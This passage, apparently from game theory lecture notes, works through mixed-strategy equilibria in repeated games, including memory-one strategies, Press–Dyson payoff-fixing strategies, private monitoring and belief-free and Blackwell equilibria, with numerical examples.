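In the profiles so far, the players never randomised their own actions. In some, a public draw decided whether a punishment began, and both players saw the result. Other equilibria require the players to randomise privately. The one-shot deviation principle still applies, but some of its inequalities become equations whose unknowns are probabilities.

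### Equations in place of inequalities

Suppose that a profile tells player i to randomise in state q. For each action a, let zᵢ(q, a) be the right side of the incentive constraint, which is the value of taking that action now and following the profile afterwards. The profile passes the test in this state if

- zᵢ(q, a) = vᵢ(q) for every action the player uses with positive probability;
- zᵢ(q, a) ≤ vᵢ(q) for every other action.

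If two of the actions in use had different values, the player would gain by dropping the worse one.

Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, shows where the probabilities come from, using a game that the players play only once.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let player 1 choose T with probability p and player 2 choose L with probability s. Player 2 gets p from L and 2(1−p) from R, which are equal when p = 2/3. Player 1 gets 2s from T and 1−s from B, which are equal when s = 1/3. Each player's probability therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs. If we raise player 1's payoff at (T, L) from 2 to 4, player 1 still chooses T with probability 2/3, but player 2's probability of L falls to 1/5. Pei remarks that this logic "sounds weird". It also explains the common mistake of looking for a player's probability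 in that player's own indifference condition, where it does not appear.

In a repeated game, a difference in continuation values can offset a difference in today's payoffs. An action that yields one point more today adds 1−δ to a player's average payoff. For the player to be indifferent, the continuation value after that action must be lower by (1−δ)/δ, which is 0.111 at δ = 0.9.

### Punishers who have to randomise

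In the running game, a player who defects holds the opponent to 0 without randomising. In many other games, an unpredictable punishment is harsher than any predictable one. Suppose player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 gets 1 by matching the choice and −1 otherwise. Player 1 gets 1 in every period if they can predict the choice, but only 0 on average if player 2 chooses each side with probability 1/2.

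Suppose that left also gives player 2 one point more than right. Player 2 would rather choose left every time, and player 1 would then match it. The players could treat a wrong mixture as a deviation if player 1 could inspect player 2's randomising device afterwards. But if player 1 sees only that player 2 chose left, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 randomised.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, solve this problem by adjusting what happens after the punishment. Their players punish a deviator for a fixed number of periods and then move to a final phase, in which everyone except the deviator receives a small bonus for having carried out the punishment. The bonus depends on the actions a punisher actually took. If those actions earned the punisher a discounted total of B extra points during a punishment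 of k periods, the final phase pays that punisher less by

(1−δ)B/δᵏ

in every period. At the start of the punishment, this reduction is worth exactly as much as the extra points, so the punisher is indifferent.

With δ = 0.9 and a three-period punishment, choosing left every time gives B = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and a reduction of 0.372. Choosing left only in the third period gives B = 0.81 and a reduction of 0.111, which matches the earlier figure because the final phase starts one period after that choice. At δ = 0.99, the reduction from choosing left every time is only 0.031 per period, so for patient players the reductions are smaller than the bonus and punishing remains worthwhile. The other players can detect and punish an action outside the mixture, and although they cannot detect the right actions played in the wrong proportions, a punisher gains nothing by changing the proportions.

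This construction works only if the punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punished. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player example in which this is impossible. All three players get 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise, so their payoffs are always equal. Two players can hold the third to 0 in a single period by choosing different actions. But whatever the players do, at least one of them faces two opponents who each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2, and can get at least 1/4 in that period by choosing it too. If w is the lowest equilibrium payoff, that player can secure (1−δ)/4 + δw, so w ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4.

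With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin use a different reward. Both players punish each other, and after a player takes an action that lowers their own payoff by c today, there is a small probability that both stop and switch to an equilibrium of the stage game. If the switch raises that player's continuation value by g, the probability must be (1−δ)c/(δg). This exceeds 1 if the players are too impatient.

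### When others see only the action

Fudenberg and Maskin found that patient players can reach the same payoffs whether or not they see each other's mixing probabilities. Their players randomise only during punishments, which never happen if everyone follows the profile, so a punishment's exact value matters little as long as it deters deviations. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which a player has to randomise even when everyone follows the profile. In these games, the payoffs players can reach depend on whether they see each other's mixing probabilities.

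In their example, player 1 stays in the game forever and meets a new player 2 each period. Each player 2 knows the history but cares only about the current payoff. The table lists player 1's payoff first, with player 1's actions in the columns.

| | Player 1: U | Player 1: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: L** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 2: M** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 2: R** | −1, −100 | 0, 3 |

Player 1 wants player 2 to choose L. Player 2 is willing to do so only if the probability of D is between 1/2 and 100/101, since R is better above that range. Player 1 does best by choosing U and D with probability 1/2 each while player 2 chooses L, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 3. If later players can see the mixing probabilities, a patient player 1 can get 3 in equilibrium.

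If only the action is observable, player 1's equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 2 at any discount factor δ. Let v* be player 1's best equilibrium payoff, and suppose v* > 2. Then player 2 must choose L with positive probability in the first period, so player 1 must be willing to choose D. Choosing D gives player 1 at most 2 today and a continuation payoff of at most v*. Hence v* ≤ 2(1−δ) + δv*, which implies v* ≤ 2, a contradiction.

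An equilibrium that pays exactly 2 shows where the missing point goes. Player 1 mixes equally and player 2 chooses L. After D, they continue. After U, a public draw sends them with probability π to the stage-game equilibrium (D, R), which pays player 1 nothing from then on. Player 1 is indifferent if

4(1−δ) + δ(1−π) × 2 = 2(1−δ) + δ × 2,

so π = (1−δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, π is 0.111. Player 1 chooses U half the time, so the arrangement ends with probability 1/18 per period and lasts 18 periods on average. Player 1 averages 3 per period until then and 0 afterwards, which is worth 2 in total. At δ = 0.4, the equation gives π = 1.5, and this equilibrium does not exist.

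Making players more patient lowers π but does not raise player 1's payoff above 2. Fudenberg and colleagues show in general that a long-run player can never get more than the payoff from the worst action in the required mixture. The limit disappears if player 1 cares only about the undiscounted long-run average. Player 1 can then get 3 again, because the payoff lost by keeping the two actions equally attractive averages out to zero.

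### Memory-one equilibria of the running game

A memory-one strategy gives a probability of cooperating for each combination of actions in the previous period. Ely and Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999, published 2002) uses randomising strategies with finitely many states to obtain equilibria that also work when players see only private signals. We can derive the simplest of these equilibria for the case in which players see each other's actions exactly.

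At the start of a period, the opponent has drawn an action that the player does not yet know. Let V_C be the player's average payoff from this period on if that action is C, and V_D if it is D. We look for a strategy for the opponent that makes the player indifferent between cooperating and defecting whichever action the opponent has drawn. The player would then gain nothing by learning the opponent's draw.

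Let x_ba be the probability that the opponent cooperates next period after the opponent played b and the player played a. For every a and b we need

V_b = (1−δ)u(a, b) + δ[x_ba V_C + (1−x_ba)V_D],

where u(a, b) is the player's payoff today. Solving for the probability gives

x_ba = (V_b − (1−δ)u(a, b) − δV_D) / (δ(V_C − V_D)).

We can choose V_C and V_D, then solve the four equations for the four probabilities. The choice is valid only if all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

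Assume first that V_C is above V_D. Defecting pays one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so x_CD is below x_CC and x_DD is below x_DC. We therefore need to check only that x_CC and x_DC are at most 1 and that x_CD and x_DD are at least 0. Substituting the payoffs and multiplying out gives

- x_CC ≤ 1 when V_C ≤ 2;
- x_DD ≥ 0 when V_D ≥ 0;
- x_CD ≥ 0 when V_C − δV_D ≥ 3(1−δ);
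- x_DC ≤ 1 when V_D + 1 − δ ≤ δV_C.

If V_C were below V_D, dividing by the negative difference would reverse the inequalities. The bounds on x_CD and x_DC would then require V_C ≥ 3 and V_D ≤ −1, which contradicts V_C < V_D. The two values also cannot be equal, because the player would defect if the future were worth the same after either action.

The widest possible gap is V_C = 2 and V_D = 0. The formulas then give x_CC = 1, x_DD = 0 and

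x_CD = (3δ−1)/(2δ), x_DC = (1−δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.8 these are 0.875 and 0.125. Substituting them back gives the required values:

| Opponent's action | Player's action | Today's part | Future part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0.2 × 2 | 0.8 × 1 × 2 | 2 |
| C | D | 0.2 × 3 | 0.8 × 0.875 × 2 | 2 |
| D | C | 0.2 × (−1) | 0.8 × 0.125 × 2 | 0 |
| D | D | 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 × 0 × 2 | 0 |

If both players use this strategy and start by cooperating, they cooperate forever and each gets 2. The profile is subgame-perfect because both actions are optimal for each player after every history.

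The formula also agrees with the earlier result that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect in the running game only at δ = 1/3. At that discount factor, x_CD = 0 and x_DC = 1, so the opponent always copies the player's last action, which is tit-for-tat.

### Solutions that are not strategies

At δ = 0.3, the same formulas give x_CD = −0.17 and x_DC = 1.17. No strategy corresponds to this solution, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting the numbers back into the equations does not reveal the problem. If the opponent cooperates and the player defects, the total is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−0.167) × 2, which is 2, as required. The values 2 and 0 also lie within the range of possible payoffs.

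At δ = 0.3, defecting against a cooperator adds 0.7 to the player's average payoff today. The harshest possible response, certain defection instead of certain cooperation, takes away only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Offsetting the gain would require a punishment harsher than certain defection, which is why the probability comes out as −0.17.

No other permitted pair of values satisfies the last two conditions at this discount factor. Raising V_C or lowering V_D makes them easier to satisfy, and they fail even at V_C = 2 and V_D = 0, the highest and lowest permitted values. With those values, both conditions become δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent punishment.

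For higher discount factors there is a whole region of feasible pairs. The table uses δ = 0.8.

| V_C | V_D | x_CC | x_CD | x_DC | x_DD | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | yes |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.625 | 1 | no |

In the last row, a player who cooperates against a defector loses 0.2 today. To be worth 1.6 in total, cooperating needs a continuation value of 2.25, but the opponent can deliver at most 2. Three of the four probabilities are feasible, so a check that skipped the last one would miss the failure.

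The order of the subscripts also matters. x_CD applies when the opponent cooperated and the player defected. Swapping x_CD and x_DC in the first row would make the opponent cooperate with probability 0.125 after being exploited and 0.875 after exploiting the player, which is close to tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, always cooperating is strictly better than any defection. But the strategy requires defection after mutual defection, so a player using it would gain by cooperating there instead, and the profile would not be subgame-perfect.

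We can also test a proposed strategy without knowing V_C and V_D. Subtracting the value equation for a defecting opponent from the one for a cooperating opponent gives

(u(a, C) − u(a′, D)) / (1 − δ(x_Ca − x_Da′)) = (V_C − V_D)/(1−δ)

for any actions a and a′ of the player. The right side is the same in all four combinations, so the left side must be too. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (2026) uses these equalities to define the strategies and notes that one of them is redundant. For the first row of the table, the four fractions are 2/0.2, 3/0.3, 3/0.3 and 4/0.4, all equal to 10.

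Rounding the probabilities breaks the equalities. Suppose the opponent uses 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.875 and 0.125. The value of always defecting against a cooperating opponent then satisfies V = 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9V, so V ≈ 2.14. Cooperating forever is worth 2, so the player strictly prefers to defect. An equilibrium with strict inequalities would survive a small enough error, but indifference requires the exact probabilities, and these change with δ. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, ask whether such equilibria survive small private shocks to payoffs.

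### How play continues after a defection

These strategies treat a defector differently from the punishment schemes. Suppose both players use the first strategy in the table and player 1 defects once while player 2 cooperates. In the next period, player 2 cooperates with probability 0.875, while player 1, whose strategy also responds to the defection, cooperates with probability only 0.125. The chance that player 1 again defects alone is therefore 0.875 × 0.875, or about 0.77. Eventually, the players settle into either permanent cooperation or permanent defection, with equal probability.

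Counting from the period of the defection, player 1 expects 2 and player 2 expects 0. The defection leaves player 1's expected payoff unchanged and lowers player 2's by 2. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, even on the path of play, so this equilibrium gives a weaker prediction than permanent punishment does when δ is above 1/3.

A player's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy alone. If the opponent cooperates in the first period with probability x₀, the player gets x₀V_C + (1−x₀)V_D. With V_C = 2 and V_D = 0, each player can therefore set the other's payoff anywhere from 0 to 2, and any pair of payoffs in that range can arise in equilibrium. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) shows more generally that if two belief-free equilibria make the same actions optimal in each period, player 1's strategy from one and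 player 2's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium.

Ely and colleagues describe each player's strategy as a separate automaton with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Only the transitions between states are random. The players draw independently, so one automaton can be in its cooperative state while the other is in its defecting state. In the public-signal profiles, a single probability φ governed a joint move by both players.

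### Payoffs above mutual cooperation

With these two fixed values, no player gets more than 2. In the running game, however, a player who sometimes defects alone can average up to 8/3 while the other still gets 0. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) reaches such payoffs by letting player 1 defect freely in some periods.

In the running game, suppose that player 1 defects in every even period without consequences. In odd periods, player 1 cooperates unless player 2 has recently defected. A defection by player 2 in the previous period raises player 1's probability of defecting by β, and a defection two periods earlier raises it by γ. Player 2 gains one point by defecting and loses three points whenever player 1 defects in response, so indifference requires

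1 = 3δβ and 1 = 3δ²γ.

If player 2 defected in both periods, player 1 must defect with probability β+γ. At δ = 0.9, β is 0.370 and γ is 0.412, which sum to 0.782. The sum is at most 1 when δ is at least about 0.768. Similarly, if player 1 defects in an odd period, player 2 defects with probability γ two periods later. On the path, player 1's payoffs alternate between 2 and 3, for a discounted average of 2.47, and player 2's alternate between 2 and −1, for a discounted average of 0.58.

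In Olszewski's own game, each player gets 1 from mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent's cooperation is then worth only two points, and the conditions become 1 = 2δβ and 1 = 2δ²γ. Each probability is feasible at δ = 0.9, but they add up to 1.17, and their sum exceeds 1 at every discount factor below 1. Half of the periods are not quite enough to punish player 2's defections in every period. Olszewski therefore lets player 1 defect freely in only m out of every 2m+1 periods. The extra period makes the probabilities feasible for patient players, and as m grows, the payoffs approach those of the original scheme.

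### Players who mix after every outcome

In a fully mixed memory-one equilibrium, both players randomise after every outcome of the previous period. Dutta and Siconolfi characterise all such equilibria in *Mixed strategy equilibria in repeated games with one‐period memory* (2010). They call one type strongly mixed, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for a game to have an equilibrium of this type and determine exactly which payoffs it can produce.

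For the running game, we can find the condition from the four inequalities above. We first need to show that a fully mixed equilibrium must make the player indifferent against each of the opponent's actions separately, since mixing requires only indifference on average. Let A be the advantage of cooperating over defecting, future included, when the opponent cooperates, and let B be the same advantage when the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, the player mixes only if

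yA + (1−y)B = 0.

The equation must hold after all four outcomes. If y were the same after all of them, the player's actions would not affect the future, and the player would defect. So y takes at least two values, and the equation can hold for more than one value only if A = B = 0.

The derivation above therefore covers every fully mixed memory-one equilibrium of the running game. All four inequalities must be strict, and values that satisfy them exist exactly when δ is above 1/3. The third row of the table is an example.

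Other prisoner's dilemmas can require more patience. With T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's payoff, fully mixed memory-one equilibria exist when δ is above both

(T−R)/(T−P) and (P−S)/(R−S).

The first fraction is the threshold for permanent punishment, and the second comes from the need to make a player willing to cooperate against a defector. Both are 1/3 in the running game. In Ali's version, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, they are 1/3 and 1/2. At δ = 0.4, permanent punishment sustains cooperation in Ali's version, but the formula with V_C = 3 and V_D = 1 gives x_CD = 0.25 and x_DC = 1.5, and the second is not a valid probability. In the running game, x_CD and x_DC add up to 1 when V_C = 2 and V_D = 0, so if one is infeasible, the other is too.

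### Fixing a co-player's payoff

The memory-one derivation never assumed that the player was rational or used a memory-one strategy. Suppose the opponent uses probabilities that satisfy the four equations. If bₜ is the opponent's action in period t, then whatever the player does,

V(bₜ) = (1−δ)uₜ + δE[V(bₜ₊₁)].

Adding these equations over all periods, as in Sorin's proof of the one-shot deviation principle, shows that the player's average payoff equals the expected value of V(b₀), which is x₀V_C + (1−x₀)V_D. The player gets exactly this payoff with any strategy. Sorin's proof gives only an upper limit because it adds inequalities.

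William Press and Freeman Dyson drew wide attention to payoff-fixing strategies in 2012, in a paper on games without discounting. They showed that a player can set the co-player's payoff to any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extended the result to discounted games and pointed out that Boerlijst and colleagues had already derived such strategies in 1997.

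One of their examples uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, with δ = 0.8. The strategy cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round and then with probabilities 0.875, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125 after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own action. Our formula gives the same four probabilities for V_C = 2.5 and V_D = 1.5, so every co-player should get 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2. Hilbe and colleagues plotted the payoffs from games against 1,000 random memory-one strategies, and the co-player's payoff was the same in every game.

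In the running game, a player can fix the co-player's payoff at any value from 0 to 2 if δ is at least 1/3. No player can fix their own payoff, because a co-player who always defects keeps it at or below 0, and one who always cooperates keeps it at or above 2.

Two players who fix each other's payoffs are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can change their own payoff. Either strategy would fix the other player's payoff even out of equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues report that some economists were unimpressed, because trigger strategies can already persuade a rational co-player to accept any payoff above that of mutual defection. But trigger strategies rely on threatening a co-player who wants a high payoff. A payoff-fixing strategy works whatever the co-player wants, but it gives them no reason to cooperate.

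The same algebra works for a weighted sum of the two payoffs. Suppose a player wants to get twice as much as the co-player. Let g be twice the co-player's payoff minus the player's own. With the player's action first, g is 2 after CC, 7 after CD, −5 after DC and 0 after DD. The player needs g to average 0. We put g in place of u in the formula, set the two values to 2 and 0, and let the player start by defecting. The probabilities are

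x_CC = 1, x_CD = (7δ−5)/(2δ), x_DC = 5(1−δ)/(2δ), x_DD = 0.

The mixing probabilities are feasible when δ is at least 5/7. At δ = 0.8 they are 1, 0.375, 0.625 and 0. With these values, the player gets 2.29 and the co-player gets 1.14 if the co-player always cooperates, and both get 0 if the co-player always defects.

Press and Dyson called such strategies extortion. The co-player's best reply is to always cooperate, since the two payoffs rise together. Two extortioners who meet both get 0, because each would need twice the other's payoff. With a *generous* strategy, the reference point is instead the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the player using it bears the larger share of any loss relative to that payoff. Hilbe and colleagues show that every generous strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

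In one experiment, people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs outscored their human co-players in every game, but generous programs earned more on average than extortionate ones. Always cooperating would have been the best reply to both kinds of program, but people became more cooperative over time only when the program was generous.

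## What mixed equilibria withstand and what breaks them, 1988 to 2025

The mixed equilibria of the running game make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the opponent is about to do. This helps when players cannot see each other's actions, because a player who is indifferent in every case does not need to work out which case applies. But the indifference depends on the exact discount factor and payoffs, and players have no positive reason to follow the profile.

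### Players who do not share a state

Under *private monitoring*, each player sees only their own signal of what the other did. A standard example is secret price-cutting, where a firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices. In the running game, suppose each player sees the other's action correctly with probability 1−ε and the opposite action with probability ε. The two players' errors are independent. We write c and d for the two signals. As with public signals, a player's realised payoff depends only on their own action and signal, and the payoff table gives the expected values.

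Each player now has to run a separate automaton on private information, and the two automata can end up in different states. Under permanent punishment, for example with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a player stays in N as long as they have always cooperated and seen only c, and otherwise moves to P for good. To test P, we compare always defecting with cooperating once and then always defecting.

- If the opponent is also in P, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating once is worth −0.1.
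- If the opponent is in N, defecting is worth v = 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05v, or 0.314, because the opponent misses a defection 5% of the time. Cooperating once is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.314 = 0.469.

Cooperating therefore gains 0.154 if the opponent is still in N and loses 0.1 if not. Punishing is optimal only if the player believes the probability that the opponent is still in N is below about 0.39.

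Suppose player 1 sees d in the first period. Player 2's strategy was to cooperate, so player 1 concludes that the signal was an error. Player 2 saw player 1's cooperation correctly with probability 0.95 and is probably still in N. Player 1 does better by cooperating, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If player 1 first sees d in the second period instead, the probability that player 2 is in N is 0.475, since player 2 may have seen a false d in the first period and begun to punish. Once player 1 has defected for a period, that probability is at most 0.05. Player 1 is in state P after all three histories but holds different beliefs about player 2's state, so testing one history per state is no longer enough.

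*On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) shows that this badly affects trigger strategies, in which players never return to cooperation once they start to defect. If players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives each player close to the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, which is 0 in the running game.

One remedy is to make a bad signal more informative. If player 2 starts in P with probability 0.1, a d signal in the first period lowers the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 being in N to 0.31, and punishing becomes optimal. In the equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara called belief-based, players randomise to create this doubt, but they must also be willing to randomise.

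### Testing the extreme beliefs

Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, give a general check for finite automata when beliefs matter. A player's value depends on both their own state and the opponent's. The value equations still form a finite linear system, with one equation per pair of states. The one-shot deviation principle still holds, but each incentive constraint averages over the opponent's possible states, weighted by the player's belief.

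Infinitely many private histories can produce infinitely many beliefs, so we can't check each belief separately. But each constraint is linear in the belief, so if it holds at two beliefs, it holds at every belief between them. We therefore only need to test the extreme points of the set of possible beliefs. In the example, a belief is a single number, which in P ranges from nearly 0 to 0.95. The constraint holds near 0 but fails at 0.95.

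To find these sets, Phelan and Skrzypacz start with a set of beliefs for each of the player's own states. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule for every action and signal, group the results by the player's next state, and repeat. The extreme points of the new sets depend only on those of the previous sets, which keeps the computation manageable. In an application to secret price-setting, they find that private monitoring undermines two-period price wars more easily than one-period ones.

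They also let a random device choose the players' initial states. The constraints are then most likely to hold if the players begin as though the game had already been running for a long time.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

A player who is indifferent both when the opponent is about to cooperate and when the opponent is about to defect is indifferent whatever they believe the opponent will do. Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999) used this to construct equilibria for almost perfect private monitoring. A full *folk theorem* says that sufficiently patient players can reach every feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than the others can hold them down to. Piccione proved a partial version, and Ely and Välimäki proved the full version for the prisoner's dilemma when signals are accurate enough.

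The four equations for the mixing probabilities need only a small correction for noise. Let x′_bc and x′_bd be the probabilities that the opponent cooperates next period after playing b and seeing c or d. The player's incentives depend on the probabilities that result from the player's actual action:

x_bC = (1−ε)x′_bc + εx′_bd and x_bD = εx′_bc + (1−ε)x′_bd.

These must equal the probabilities from the noiseless formula. Writing g for x_bC − x_bD and solving gives

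x′_bc = x_bC + εg/(1−2ε) and x′_bd = x_bD − εg/(1−2ε).

With δ = 0.8, V_C = 1.5 and V_D = 0.5, the noiseless probabilities are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so g is 0.25. If ε = 0.05, the corrected probabilities are 0.889, 0.611, 0.389 and 0.111. The opponent has to respond more strongly to a signal because the signal is sometimes wrong.

The earlier values V_C = 2 and V_D = 0 no longer work, because they would require a cooperation probability above 1 after mutual cooperation. Requiring x′_Cc ≤ 1 and x′_Dd ≥ 0 gives

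V_C ≤ 2 − ε/(1−2ε) and V_D ≥ ε/(1−2ε).

At ε = 0.05, the highest V_C is 1.94 and the lowest V_D is 0.06. With δ = 0.8, the strategy that achieves both cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.853, 0.147 and 0. The loss ε/(1−2ε) has the same source as the loss (1−p)/(p−q) under public signals, and equals it when p = 1−ε and q = ε. If ε is 1/3 or more, no permitted V_C exceeds any permitted V_D, so this construction fails.

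### The general theory of belief-free equilibria

Ely and colleagues call a profile *belief-free* if, after every pair of private histories, each player's remaining strategy is a best reply to the opponent's actual remaining strategy. A player who secretly learned the opponent's history would have no reason to change plans. Every such profile is a *sequential equilibrium*, the usual solution concept under private monitoring, where each player's plan is optimal given the beliefs that the player's history supports.

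In each period of a belief-free equilibrium, each player has a set of actions that are optimal whatever has happened before. Ely and colleagues call the pair of sets a *regime*. In the equilibrium above, the regime always contains both actions for both players. In Olszewski's scheme, where player 1 defects freely in some periods, the regimes alternate.

They then adapt the idea of a self-generating set. For player 1, the set of payoffs is now an interval, and player 2's private information determines where in the interval player 1 is. In a given regime, the interval generates a value v if player 2 has a mixture of permitted actions, and promises from the interval that depend on player 2's own action and signal, such that

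- every action the regime permits player 1 is worth exactly v;
- no other action is worth more than v.

If regimes vary at random, the conditions apply to the average over regimes. A pair of intervals that generates all its own values is *strongly self-generating*, and all the payoffs in it are belief-free equilibrium payoffs. One can find the largest such pair by starting from the feasible payoffs and repeatedly keeping only what the current intervals generate.

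Two states per player are enough. By the same argument as for the bang-bang property, player 2 can give player 1 any promised value by moving at random between a state worth the most to player 1 and one worth the least. In the running game with δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, these states are "cooperate", worth 1.94, and "defect", worth 0.06.

With patient players and vanishing noise, player 1's highest payoff in a regime is the payoff from the *worst* permitted action when player 2 chooses the permitted mixture that maximises it. The worst action sets the limit because player 1 must be indifferent among all permitted actions, and player 2 can only impose fines on the better ones. Player 1's lowest payoff is the payoff from the best action, permitted or not, when player 2 chooses the permitted mixture that minimises it. In the running game, with both actions permitted, the highest payoff is 2 and the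 lowest is 0.

Most games do not work out so well. Consider a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

With both actions permitted, player 2 can hold player 1 to 2 by choosing R, but can guarantee player 1 no more than 3 by choosing L, because player 1's worst action against L is B, which gives 3. The players can also repeat the equilibrium (T, L), which gives 4 each. Ely and colleagues find that belief-free equilibria reach only the payoffs in the region with corners (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). A folk theorem would add payoffs close to (2, 3.5). In another of their examples, the only belief-free payoff is 1/5 each, however patient the players are, although alternating between two action profiles would give each about 1/2.

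The prisoner's dilemma is exceptional because defecting holds the opponent's payoff to at most 0, the bottom of the relevant range, and cooperating guarantees the opponent at least 2, the top of that range.

Later work overcame some of these limits by letting players collect evidence before acting on it. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of any accuracy. In Ely and colleagues' account of the construction, players keep the same action for a long review phase, then decide whether to reward or punish. With ε = 0.4, where the simple two-state strategy fails, 100 periods of cooperation produce about 40 bad signals and 100 periods of defection produce about 60, so a player can usually tell cooperation from defection. Matsushima chooses the transitions so that the best deviation is to defect throughout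 the phase. Because the signals are independent, players learn nothing during the phase about whether they are passing the review.

Sugaya (2011) proved that the folk theorem generically holds under private monitoring for any number of players if each player has enough possible signals. The shortfall in games like the stag hunt is therefore a limitation of belief-free strategies and need not arise from private monitoring itself.

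### When the discount factor is slightly wrong

Return to exact monitoring and the strategy solved for δ = 0.8, which cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.875, 0.125 and 0. Suppose that the opponent uses it and is about to cooperate. A player who always defects gets 3 today, and the opponent forgives with probability 0.875, so

V = 3(1−δ) + 0.875δV, or V = 3(1−δ)/(1−0.875δ).

Always cooperating is worth 2 at every discount factor. At δ = 0.8, V is also 2. At δ = 0.7, V is 2.32, so the player strictly prefers to defect, and the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, V is 1.41, so the player strictly prefers to cooperate. The profile is still a Nash equilibrium, because both players cooperate on the path, but it is not subgame-perfect. After mutual defection, the strategy prescribes defecting forever, which is worth 0, while always cooperating from that point is worth 0.59.

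Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, had found the same sensitivity in pure strategies. They call a strategy *reactive* if it depends only on the opponent's past actions, as tit-for-tat does. If two histories leave player 2 with the same remaining strategy, subgame perfection requires player 1 to get the same payoff after both, since player 1 is best-replying to the same strategy. When player 2's strategy is reactive, this applies to any two histories that differ only in player 2's own actions.

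If mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only if a lone defector gets 1/(1−δ) and a lone cooperator gets −δ/(1−δ). Halving the payoffs in the running example gives the lone defector 1.5 and the lone cooperator −0.5. Both equations then give δ = 1/3, the value found earlier.

Kalai and colleagues then ask which equilibria remain if player 1's discount factor can vary, even within a tiny interval. Player 1's payoff after each history is a power series in δ, and two power series that agree throughout an interval have the same coefficients. Player 1 must therefore get the same payoff in every period after both histories. The four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are all different, so the paths of play must also be identical. This means player 2's past actions never affect future play, so player 2 always defects, and player 1 then does too. The result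 does not cover permanent punishment, because a player who has defected continues to defect, which makes the strategy depend on the player's own past actions.

### Equilibria for every high discount factor

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* extends this to mixed strategies. A *Blackwell equilibrium* is a single strategy profile that is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ above some threshold. Recalculating the mixing probabilities for each δ does not meet this standard, because it produces a different profile each time.

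**Exact monitoring.** Suppose a player randomises between two actions. The difference between their discounted payoffs is a power series,

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …,

where d₀ is the difference in today's payoffs. If the player is indifferent throughout an interval of discount factors, every coefficient is zero, including d₀. Players can therefore randomise only among actions that give them the same payoff today. In the running game d₀ is always 1 or −1, so no randomising is possible, and all the mixed equilibria of the previous section fail.

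This rules out no payoffs in the running game, because pure defection is already the harshest punishment. It can rule out payoffs in games where the harshest punishment requires mixing. In one example, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by randomising between L and R, but R always pays player 2 more. Randomising between L and M, which pay player 2 equally, holds player 1 only to 3/4, and the best pure punishment holds player 1 to 1. The folk theorem still holds with 3/4 as player 1's lower limit, provided the set of payoffs above the players' limits has full dimension.

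With public signals, randomising can raise payoffs even on the path of play. In the running game with p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the best symmetric payoff is 1, as before, if both players cooperate for certain. If each cooperates with probability 0.95, a defection occasionally coincides with the other player's, which makes a bad signal very likely. Defections are then easier to detect, and the best symmetric payoff for very patient players rises to 1.04.

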